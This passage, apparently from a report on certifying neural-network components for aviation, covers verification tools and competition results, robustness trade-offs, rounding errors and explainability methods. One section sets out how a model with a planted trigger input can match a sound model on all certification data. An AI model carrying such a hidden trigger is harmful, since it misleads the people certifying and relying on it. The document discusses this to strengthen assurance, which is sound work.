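They tried it on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the drone collision-avoidance system that MLEAP also studied. The system's original lookup table takes up more than 2 gigabytes. The 45 networks that replace it have 300 nodes each and take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network takes as input the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The table shows some of the ten properties.

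| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distant, much slower intruder never pushes the score for "clear of conflict" past a set limit | 45 | Proved on 41, no answer on 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23 hours |
| With an intruder directly ahead and moving towards the drone, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved on all | 8 hours |
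| With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the last advisory, the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The last violation was a real defect, a difference from the original table that simulations had also shown. The plan was to correct it by retraining. The 35 violations of the second property were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory. A proof can only be as good as the property being proved, so engineers have to examine unexpected counterexamples before they change the model.

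Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five points. The network tolerated a change of 0.1 in every input at three points, but failed with a change of 0.05 at the other two. Proving robustness at one of the three points took 6 seconds for a change of 0.01 and four hours for 0.1. Global robustness was much harder to prove because the program has to compare two copies of the network over the whole input space, and it succeeded only on small networks.

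Katz and colleagues prove that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete by showing how to turn a standard logic problem into a network. Checking a proposed counterexample takes one run of the network, but nobody knows a method that always finds one, or rules it out, in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. This result concerns the hardest cases and does not predict how long a particular network will take to verify. In the 2026 competition, three tools each settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case, although some of these cases had originally taken days or never finished.

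### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Like the interval calculation, the leading tools start by computing bounds, but they pass linear expressions through the network instead of plain ranges. This preserves much of the relationship between nodes that share inputs. In the worked example, it gives the exact minimum of 0.1 immediately.

The bounds lose precision at a node whose sum *z* can be negative or positive. If *z* lies between *l* < 0 and *u* > 0, the tool replaces the bent ReLU with a straight line above it:

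ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*)

For *z* between −1 and 3, the line gives 0.75 at *z* = 0, where the true output is 0. Such errors can add up over many layers until the final bounds are useless.

The tool then branches by splitting such a node into *z* ≤ 0 and *z* ≥ 0, where the ReLU is linear and the error disappears, or by splitting the range of an input. In the worked example, even plain intervals prove the property if the developer splits the range of *x*₁ at 0.95 and 1.0, because the lower limits for *y* in the three parts are then 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1. A tool keeps splitting until it has proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time. The developer should count a timeout as a failure to prove robustness.

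### What verifiers could do in 2026

The 2026 winner was α,β-CROWN, a tool of this kind that runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main part of the competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, settled 3,108. The competition has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 main benchmarks in 2025, and the 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks.

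The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Network | Weights and other parameters | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of a mechanical part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
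| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Levy and Perl consider formal verification unworkable beyond a few thousand nodes, but the results for the larger networks contradict this. However, a network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some VGG16 cases change only one pixel, which leaves most of the network's nodes in a fixed state. The transformers are tiny, but they use operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the benchmark's designers removed the easy cases.

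The road sign classifiers show that a model can be accurate but far from robust. The most accurate one recognised 96 per cent of German signs. When the benchmark allowed every pixel to change by 1 to 15 brightness levels, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of the 45 cases, and no tool proved robustness in any case.

These totals do not predict how many cases a tool will settle on a new component. The people who propose benchmarks often select cases that are neither trivial nor hopeless, and teams can tune their tools. A developer has to try the tools on the actual network and range of disturbances.

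### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for networks of any size. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent answer. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the most frequent answer has a probability of at least *p*, then no change shorter than

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

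The developer has to estimate *p* by sampling, so the guarantee is statistical. Suppose that σ is 0.25, pixel values range from 0 to 1, and all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer. Then *p* is at least 0.9931 with 99.9 per cent confidence, and *R* is 0.62. If all of 100,000 copies get the same answer, *R* is 0.95, so a hundred times as much computing increases the radius by about half.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed model, so the aircraft would have to run that model. At ten frames a second and 1,000 copies per frame, the aircraft's computer would have to run the network 10,000 times a second. With fewer copies, the component would more often return no answer or a less certain one.

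The radius is also smaller than it looks. If every value in a 224 by 224 colour image rises by the same amount, the length of the change is 388 times that amount. A radius of 0.95 therefore covers a uniform rise of only 0.0025, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. The same radius covers a large change to a single pixel, so smoothing can help against a few faulty pixels but not against the change in brightness when a cloud passes in front of the sun.

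### Networks with limited sensitivity

Instead of analysing a finished network, a developer can build one whose output cannot change quickly. Such a network satisfies

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ *L*‖*x* − *x*′‖

for every pair of inputs, where *L* is its sensitivity limit. If no score of a classifier changes faster than this and the best score leads the next by *m*, the answer cannot change within a distance of *m* / (2*L*). This takes one run of the network, so a component could report the distance with every answer in service.

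Training usually enforces the limit layer by layer, since multiplying the layers' limits gives a limit for the whole network. The product can be much larger than the true sensitivity. In the worked example, an error of ε in each input changes the hidden nodes by at most 2ε, and the output by at most three times that, or 6ε. The true limit is 4ε. At ε = 0.1, the product allows *y* to fall by 0.6 from its undisturbed value of 0.5, which is too loose a limit to prove a property that is true.

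The method can handle large networks because the proof needs no search. The drawback arises in training, where the limit prevents the network from responding sharply even when the task requires it. For example, a detector that must distinguish a runway from a parallel taxiway may depend on a small part of the image, such as the markings.

### What MLEAP found

EASA's MLEAP study compared three families of methods for showing robustness. Galibert and colleagues found that most verifiable robustness properties are local. The exceptions are properties of components with so few inputs that a tool can cover the whole input space. In the 2026 competition, for example, three tools settled all 12 properties over the entire state space for control networks with two to six inputs.

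| Method | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests | Simple to apply, and can also assess the training algorithm | Need carefully prepared data, and cannot sample a large input space exhaustively |
| Formal proofs | Cover every input in a region | Usually limited to small regions, and most tools are still academic |
| Field trials and expert judgement | Practical, with the complete system running | Little insight into the model and less confidence in the result |

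Galibert and colleagues suggest reserving the third family for low-criticality applications and recommend combining methods to cover more of the input space. They applied the methods to cases from aviation, space, cars and healthcare, and concluded that applicants can meet EASA's requirements on robustness and stability. However, the consortium based its ratings of each method's suitability on prior judgement rather than on the results of those trials.

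EASA uses "stability" for ordinary changes in the input and "robustness" for adverse ones, while the ISO/IEC standards use "robustness" for both. A developer who submits the same evidence under both frameworks should state exactly which property it demonstrates instead of relying on the word "robustness".

The project had drawn on *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023), by EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, which concluded that verification tools needed further development before they could handle models with many inputs. In 2026, seven tools each proved or disproved every property in Collins Aerospace's benchmark on the life of mechanical parts. The benchmark's networks have at most 800 inputs, though, while even a small camera image has thousands.

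### Whether small pixel changes are the wrong test

The National Academies and Alur and colleagues criticise robustness research for focusing on small pixel changes. In service, a cloud darkens the whole runway, and fog hides the far end more than the near end. Both changes are large when measured pixel by pixel. A brightness change of 20 per cent of the full range is 51 steps out of 255, whereas the networks in the next table were trained to withstand at most 8. Raising the pixel limit to cover the cloud would also include many images that no camera could produce, such as one with random speckles 51 steps deep. A detector might fail on those images without being unsafe.

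One option is to verify the natural variation itself. For example, the developer lets a single number *b* set the brightness of the whole image and proves the property for every *b* in its range. This is much easier than letting 150,528 values vary independently, because the verifier has only one range to split. The MetaRoom benchmark does something similar for camera movements in a room. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 cases, but the movements are tiny, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre. An aircraft at 70 metres a second covers that distance in about 0.14 microseconds, so the result covers far less than a full approach.

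When a variation has no simple formula, researchers place a second network in front of the component. This network generates an image from a few numbers, and the verifier examines both networks together. In one benchmark, the numbers are an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. The tools check whether the steering network stays close to a simple approximation, and nine tools settled all 60 cases. Such a proof covers much larger changes than pixel noise, but only for images the generator can produce. The developer still has to show that real images resemble the generated ones, and the same problem arises with a simulator.

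The objection is weak for components that read a few measurements. In ACAS Xu, distances and speeds are what vary in service, so a proof over a range of them can be the main evidence. The objection is also weaker when proofs are used for sensor noise, which does consist of small, separate pixel changes.

The objection largely holds for cameras. Galibert and colleagues distinguish changes to pixels, domains, objects, scenes and whole scenarios, and existing proofs mostly cover changes to pixels. Delseny and colleagues had already asked how to measure whether two images are similar, and no pixel distance measures this for fog. The runway detector will need tests in real and simulated weather even if a verifier can prove that it is robust to noise.

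### The cost in accuracy

Training a network to be provably robust usually makes it less accurate on unaltered inputs. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks of one design, each trained to withstand a particular change in every pixel. The CIFAR-10 dataset has small photographs in 10 classes, and TinyImageNet has slightly larger ones in 200.

| Images | Permitted change, in brightness steps of 255 | Correct without changes | Correct and proved robust | Unsettled after 1,000 seconds |
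|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Raising the permitted change from 2 steps to 8 lowered ordinary accuracy by 26 percentage points. Part of the gap between the two accuracy columns comes from the verifier's limits, since some of the images it could not settle may be robust.

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if the permitted disturbance can make images of different classes, such as a runway and a taxiway, identical. If the classes remain clearly distinct, a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists in principle, and the loss comes from the training method, the amount of data or the limits of the proof. A developer should therefore check whether people can still classify the most disturbed images correctly before requiring a network to do so.

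Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how common the disturbance is. Suppose detector A misleads on one approach in 2,000 in normal conditions but on one in 20 when there is heavy sensor noise. Detector B misleads on one in 1,250 in either case. If heavy noise affects 1 per cent of approaches, the overall rates are

A: 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0010

B: 0.0008

B is safer, although A would do better in an ordinary test on clean images. If heavy noise affects only one approach in a thousand, A's rate falls to about 0.00055 and A is the better choice. This comparison does not apply to deliberate attacks, because an attacker decides how often they occur.

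### Rounding and other errors in proofs

Most proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round. In single precision, a common number format for networks, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 from that leaves 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Two programs with the same weights can therefore produce slightly different outputs if they add the numbers in a different order, and a property that only just holds in exact arithmetic may fail in one of them.

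Verifiers also make rounding errors. Reluplex may perform millions of steps on one network, and using exact fractions would make it at least ten times slower. It therefore uses ordinary computer arithmetic, measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restores its equations if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues state that this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee that they are correct.

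A developer can allow for rounding errors by proving a stricter limit than the one required. If rounding can change the output by at most 0.001, proving that the exact *y* is at least 0.01 is enough to show that the computed *y* stays above 0. The verifier must also account for rounding in its own calculations, for example by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, does this when it runs on ordinary processors, though its team does not claim the same for graphics processors.

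Rounding had caused trouble in the competition itself because earlier rules accepted counterexamples that violated the property only within a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026, the organisers required the input to lie exactly within the permitted range and recalculated the output with one reference program. If the output met the conditions for a counterexample only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool kept its points, but its result could not overturn another tool's proof.

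Programming mistakes in verifiers are a separate risk. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once and the last-placed tool 955 times. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. But the benchmark's designers had removed every case for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose faulty verifiers.

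An authority can check a counterexample by running the network, but it has to trust the tool that reports a proof. The competition's organisers want verifiers to eventually write out each proof in a form that a separate program can check. Until then, a developer can run two tools and compare the results, provided the tools don't share the code that their proofs depend on. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN, for example, calculate their bounds with the same library, so a mistake in that library could cause both to report the same false proof.

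## What explanations can contribute to certification

If every runway in the data has grass beside it, accuracy and robustness tests may not reveal that a network relies on the grass. An explanation might reveal this by showing which parts of the image affect the output. But explanations can be wrong, so an authority that accepts them as evidence needs a way to check them.

### Who needs an explanation

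Developers use explanations to find faults, with full access to the weights and plenty of time. Assessors have to judge whether the developer's evidence supports its claims. A pilot has a few seconds to decide whether to follow the display. An accident investigator may have months, but depends on what the aircraft recorded. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) likewise matches explanation methods to the aims of different groups.

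Cima and colleagues distinguish explanations of a whole model from explanations of a single output. They expect pilots to use only the second kind and the other groups to use both. A usable explanation has to leave out most of the network's calculations, possibly including the ones that matter.

### What EASA asks for

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper distinguishes two kinds of explainability. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, authorities and investigators. It applies at every AI level, and its depth depends mainly on how critical the component is. Operational explainability is for the system's users, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers.

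The need for operational explainability depends on the AI level. At Level 1A, where the system only improves what a person perceives, existing rules for cockpit design are enough. From Level 1B, where the system helps with a decision, users need reasons they can weigh. At Level 3B there is no user to inform. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that Proposed Issue 3 keeps the distinction between the two kinds of explainability.

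| Objectives | Kind | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01, EXP-02 | Development | List who needs explanations, apart from the users, and what for |
| EXP-03 | Development | Choose and document methods that meet those needs |
| EXP-04 to EXP-08 | Development | Provide a confidence indication, monitor inputs and outputs, and record the results |
| EXP-09 | Development | Record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards |
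| EXP-10 | Operational | State which outputs need an explanation |
| EXP-11, EXP-12 | Operational | Make explanations clear, and useful for judging whether an output is appropriate |
| EXP-13, EXP-14 | Operational | Set the level of detail, and let users adjust it if the system allows customisation |
| EXP-15, EXP-16 | Operational | Set the timing, and provide more detail on request |
| EXP-17 | Operational | Ensure that the explanation is valid |
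| EXP-18, EXP-19 | Operational | Train users to respond to the monitors, and warn them of unsafe conditions |

Under EXP-02, explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help to detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. In conventional software, tracing code to requirements supports that last claim. For EXP-03, EASA suggests methods from the CoDANN II report but calls them illustrative and expects research to change them.

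The recording required by EXP-09 may help investigators more than any explanation shown in the cockpit. It has to let them reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, and an airborne system needs to store it in crash-resistant memory. A frozen network can process the same inputs again, so investigators with a complete recording can apply explanation methods developed after the accident.

For pilots, the timing of an explanation matters as much as its content. EASA wants the crew to know before a system lowers the landing gear, because this changes how the aircraft performs. In an emergency, an explanation may not help in real time and can come later. Pilots who have been trained in how the system works can often interpret its behaviour without an explanation. Some explanations should reduce a pilot's trust in the system, such as a message that it is malfunctioning.

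EXP-17 concerns validity, or whether an explanation is true, which makes it the most important objective for anyone who wants to use explanations as evidence. But it is only one sentence long, and EASA suggests no means of compliance for it, although it does for EXP-11 to EXP-16, which deal with clarity, relevance, detail and timing.

### Models that people can read

In a small decision tree or a linear formula with fewer than ten meaningful variables, the model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misdescribe it. Take a rule that warns of ice when

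humidity − 10 × temperature > 60

with humidity in per cent and temperature in degrees Celsius. An engineer can see that the rule warns at −15° even in fairly dry air and ask a meteorologist whether it should.

How readable a model is depends on its size and its inputs. Nobody can understand a decision tree with 10,000 branches, and a linear formula over the 150,528 values of a small colour image is just as hard to understand, because no single pixel means anything on its own.

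### Heat maps and Shapley values

A heat map colours the parts of an image that affected the output most. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. This can miss inputs that matter. Consider

*y* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)

Suppose an output depends only on *x*, and is 0 at *x* = 0 and 1 at *x* = 2, but slight changes around *x* = 2 have no effect. A gradient map at *x* = 2 would wrongly mark *x* as irrelevant. Other methods cover one patch of the image at a time and measure how the output changes, or use coarser patterns deeper in the network, as Grad-CAM does.

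A heat map shows which parts of an image the network is sensitive to, but not which features in those parts it is responding to. If the map has a bright band along the runway's edge, the network could be responding to the painted line or to the boundary with the grass.

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the output. Suppose a model scores the risk of ice from 0 to 100 and its average score is 10. On a particular day, knowing only the temperature raises the expected score to 30, knowing only the humidity raises it to 20, and knowing both raises it to 70. Each input's contribution depends on which one is known first, so the Shapley value averages that contribution over the possible orders.

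| Order | Temperature adds | Humidity adds |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature first | 20 | 40 |
| Humidity first | 50 | 10 |
| Average | 35 | 25 |

The two shares add up to 60, the difference between this day's score and the average. With *n* inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations, so SHAP, the usual family of tools, generally has to estimate the values or use the structure of a particular kind of model.

The result also depends on how the tool fills in an unknown input. Suppose a second model ignores humidity and outputs 50 on cold days and 0 on warm ones. Half the days are cold, and only the cold days are humid. On a cold day, the output is 25 above average. If the tool draws the missing temperature from all days, temperature gets the whole 25. If it draws the temperature only from equally humid days, each input gets 12.5, although the model never uses humidity. Drawing from all days is better for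 finding out what the model uses, but it means running the model on warm, humid days that never occur. An assessor cannot interpret SHAP values without knowing how the tool filled in the unknown inputs.

### Counterfactuals, concepts and training examples

A counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have changed the answer. With humidity at 90 per cent and a temperature of 1°, the readable rule above warns of ice. It would stop warning at 3°, or at 70 per cent humidity. Both counterfactuals are correct, but a user who sees only one won't learn that the other change would also stop the warning. Anyone can check a counterfactual by running the model, which makes it unusually good evidence. For images, the developer has to restrict the search to realistic changes, or the search will find the same imperceptible pixel noise as an attack.

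Concept-based methods test whether a concept that people recognise, such as snow, affects a network's output. The developer collects images with and without snow, finds the direction in the network's internal values that separates them, and measures how the "runway" score changes along it. This can reveal an effect of snow only if someone thinks to test for it. If all the snowy images are also bright, the direction may represent brightness instead.

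Tracing an output to training examples is most useful for finding faulty data. The exact method retrains the model without one example and checks whether the output changes, which would take 100,000 training runs for 100,000 examples. Tools therefore estimate the effect or find the training images that the network represents most similarly to the input image. If the detector mistakes a taxiway for a runway and the image resembles ten mislabeled training images, the developer knows which labels to correct. Similarity alone does not prove that those images caused the error.

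Engineers can also look inside the network. Cima and colleagues discuss displaying a network's filters, the small grids of weights it slides across an image. The first layer of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, has 96 filters that can be drawn as small colour pictures. A later layer has 384 filters with 256 channels each, which nobody can usefully draw. Noisy filters may indicate too little training, but tidy ones do not show that training succeeded. Another method generates an image *x* that maximises

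*g*(*x*) − *R*(*x*)

where *g* is the activity of one part of the network and *R* penalises unnatural images. The result is at least a picture, though people still have to decide what it depicts.

### A classifier that relied on snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs deliberately chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed its answers for ten other photographs to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight answers were right, but the classifier labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky.

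The students then saw explanations from LIME, in which the patches that counted towards "wolf" were snow. LIME hides patches of an image at random and fits a simple formula to the effect on the model's output.

| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Students who trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Students who mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations exposed a fault that an 80 per cent score had partly hidden. The case was easy because the cue was obvious and the viewers knew what kind of fault to look for. There was also no comparison group that looked at the ten photographs a second time without the explanations.

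### Whether explanations reflect the model

A heat map can look convincing without depending on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards. A map that describes the trained network should change completely. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces sharper pictures, hardly changed when the later layers were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Cima and colleagues cite this result as a warning that some methods describe the data rather than the model.

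This check is easy to run and could be a minimum condition for any heat map in a certification file. It can only disqualify a method, since a map may change with the weights and still mark the wrong pixels. Developers can also remove the highest-ranked parts of an image and check whether the output changes more than when they remove random parts. But images with holes are unlike the training data, so the holes themselves may cause some of the change.

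Written explanations have a similar problem. Priyadershi and colleagues added fog, darkness and other disturbances to driving clips and gave them to a driving model that writes down its intended action, the object it is reacting to and its reason. They examined 19,461 cases in which the planned path had shifted by an unusually large amount. The written account changed in 48.4 per cent of them and stayed the same in the rest, even though the car would have taken quite a different path.

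### Whether explanations help their users

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested heat maps on 457 US hospital clinicians. The clinicians diagnosed the cause of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The heat maps for these models highlighted irrelevant features such as bone density, so an attentive clinician could have noticed the fault. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time.

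| AI model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased models, which could be due to chance. The clinicians saw much the same kind of clue that the students had used to find the snow. A pilot is more like the clinicians than the students, because pilots are experts in the task but not in how networks fail, and they have less time than either group.

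Readable models can mislead too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran experiments with 3,800 people. In most of the experiments, participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw a simple formula with its weights predicted the model's output better than those who saw a black box. But they were worse at noticing the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because the extra information distracted them.

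These studies show that a developer who claims an explanation helps pilots catch errors has to test it with pilots and include cases in which the component is wrong. Asking pilots whether they understood the explanation or found it useful would not be enough. The studies do not show that explanations fail in cockpits.

### Tests derived from safety standards

In June 2026, Priyadershi and colleagues published 19 criteria for judging explanation methods from an assessor's perspective. They derived the criteria from ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS, and grouped them into seven stages of a vehicle's safety work. Each criterion tests whether a method's type of output could contain the information a standard requires. For instance, SHAP fails the criterion that requires a chain of causes, because its output is a ranked list.

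| Method | Criteria satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model, a diagram of causes and effects | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactuals | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasons from the model | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

A satisfied criterion earns two points and a partly satisfied one earns one. For each stage, they calculate the gap between causal and non-causal methods by subtracting the best non-causal score from the best causal score and dividing by the maximum. Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum is 8 points. The causal diagram scores 8 and counterfactuals score 3, which gives a gap of (8 − 3) / 8, or about 62 per cent. The gap is 50 per cent for data management and for incident investigation. At the other four stages, non-causal methods score at least as well as causal ones.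 They base their view that the standards require causal explanations on the gaps at the first three stages mentioned.

The scores depend only on the form of an explanation, so a causal diagram with every arrow reversed could still receive the top score. In the trial on driving clips, the causal model correctly identified which disturbance had occurred from the later signals 30.4 per cent of the time, no better than the 30.8 per cent achieved by always naming the most common disturbance. This task is close to what an incident investigator needs to do, and incident investigation is one of the stages that supposedly require such a model.

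SHAP, which fails the criteria for that stage, was more useful in practice. Among failures that left the model's written reasons unchanged, it ranked the actual disturbance in its top five in 52.9 per cent of cases. The ranking had a weak basis, because the SHAP values came from a fitted model that accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in how far the planned path shifted. Priyadershi and colleagues accept that SHAP can help to select possible causes for further tests. They scored all the methods themselves and plan to have outside raters repeat the scoring. For now, an assessor could use the criteria only to reject explanations of the wrong kind.

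### Whether certified predictions are enough

In August 2026, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, proved that some bad models are indistinguishable from good ones in every measure of predictions on the certification data. They start with a reliable model whose score is *s*(*x*) and build another:

*s*′(*x*) = *s*(*x*) + *Wv*

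Here *W* is a large weight and *v* is an input that is zero throughout the certification data, such as a sensor channel that was idle during the tests or a trigger that someone planted in the training data. Both models give identical outputs on the certification data, so they have the same accuracy, calibration and confidence there. If *v* becomes 1 in service, the second model's score shifts by *W* and its answers can change. An engineer who measures how strongly each model's score depends on *v* finds 0 for the first model and *W* for the second.

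The input does not have to be exactly zero. When Shakhovska and colleagues let *v* vary with a standard deviation of up to 0.1, a standard measure of prediction reliability differed between the models by less than 0.005, but their measure of explanation quality, which runs from 0 to 1, still differed by about 0.4.

The proof is sound but narrower than the title suggests, because it covers only measures calculated from outputs on the certification data. A tester who sets *v* to 1 and runs both models will see the difference without access to the weights. A robustness proof over a range that includes *v* = 1 would also reveal it, although Shakhovska and colleagues list certified robustness among the methods that cannot.

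Measuring sensitivity can also fail. If *W* × ReLU(*v* − 0.5) replaces *Wv*, the score no longer responds to small changes around *v* = 0. The good and bad models then have identical gradients on all the certification data, but their scores still differ by *W*/2 at *v* = 1. The method also requires specifying how much the model should depend on each input, which is easier for temperature and humidity than for pixels.

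The theorem therefore formalizes the familiar limit that a test score cannot cover inputs missing from the data. Explanations are one way to look for such hidden dependence, alongside deliberate tests and proofs.

### The dispute over readable models

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, Rudin (2019) argues that explaining a black box afterwards is the wrong approach. If a simple explanatory model agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent of cases, and the user does not know which ones. If it agreed every time, the black box would be unnecessary. Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. A list of three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use.

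That evidence comes mostly from tables with a few meaningful columns. Cima and colleagues set readable models aside because they assumed that such models could not perform well enough for their intended applications, which process camera images. They did not test this assumption, but they had good reason to make it, because readable methods for images usually still rely on a deep network to turn pixels into features, so only the last step is readable. Even a fully readable runway detector would exceed the limit of one in a thousand if it gave misleading output on one approach in 300.

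Others consider performance evidence sufficient. Delseny and colleagues would let some models remain black boxes, and Levy and Perl's proposed statistical test treats every model as a black box. For the runway detector with a monitor, 2,995 representative approaches without a failure are enough, and a heat map would not reduce that number.

Cima and colleagues add that aviation already relies on human brains, which nobody can explain in full. In their view, checked data and a sound learning process explain a network better than anyone can explain a complex human decision. They concede that the main weakness of the comparison is that people, unlike networks, have a long record of coping with situations outside their training.

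Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, call for a move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". They propose checking explanations against physical laws, observing how they change under stress, and treating inconsistent explanations as a sign of uncertainty. This approach is most attractive for rare events, which tests seldom cover. A model that predicts structural loads from the correct physical relationships is more likely to be right in a gust unlike any in its data. But Vinuesa and colleagues report no certification project that used this approach, and they warn that explanations can create a false sense of understanding.

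In most cases, the type of input should determine what evidence is required. Where a component reads a few measurements, a developer should have to try a readable model first and justify anything more complex. Proofs can also provide assurance for these components when the model is unreadable. For example, tools have proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which are unreadable, over whole ranges of inputs. For camera components, performance has to be the main evidence, because neither readable models nor proofs cover the task yet. Developers can then use explanations to guide their search for conditions that the test data missed.

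### Claims an explanation can support

Explanations are much better at revealing a fault than at showing that there is none. If heat maps suggest that the detector uses grass, the developer can replace the grass with sand in the test images and count the extra errors. That test establishes the fault whether or not the heat maps were accurate.

Showing that the detector uses no such cue is far harder. If an expert examines 299 randomly chosen heat maps and finds nothing suspicious, this gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of all such maps would look suspicious to that expert. The detector could still use a cue that the heat maps do not mark or the expert does not recognise.

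| Claim | What an explanation can contribute | What the developer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies on an unwanted cue | A lead | Tests with the cue changed |
| The model relies on no unwanted cue | Some support, if searches with several methods find nothing | Varied test data, and proofs where possible |
| A small readable model follows a stated rule | Direct evidence from inspection | A check that the rule itself is right |
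| The failure rate is below a limit | Nothing directly | Enough representative tests |
| A particular condition caused an accident | A hypothesis | Recorded inputs, run again without that condition |
| Pilots can tell when to disregard the output | A possible aid | Trials with pilots in which the component is sometimes wrong |

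## Monitoring the component in operation and limiting the damage of its errors

A trained component still has undiscovered errors after tests, proofs and explanations. Designers therefore add parts that detect some of these errors in service and prevent them from causing harm. A runtime monitor is a separate function that checks the component's inputs or outputs during operation and triggers a safe response if it finds a problem. For the runway detector, the response is to remove the runway from the display and tell the pilot, who can land by other means. If a component steers the aircraft, something else has to take over.

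### Checking the operating conditions

The simplest monitor compares measurements with the ranges in the operational design domain. If the domain allows approaches up to 4° to the side of the runway and satellite navigation puts the aircraft at 5°, the monitor withholds the image from the network. Engineers can write this rule as conventional software and certify it in the usual way.

A monitor of this kind can only enforce limits on quantities that an instrument measures. Cima and colleagues suggest also measuring properties of the image itself, such as its brightness, contrast and variation in pixel values. They recommend measuring parts of the image separately, because a distant helicopter may occupy one pixel out of 12 million. They also warn that correcting an image can hide a problem. A dark image that software has brightened will pass a brightness check but may still lack the detail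 the network needs.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

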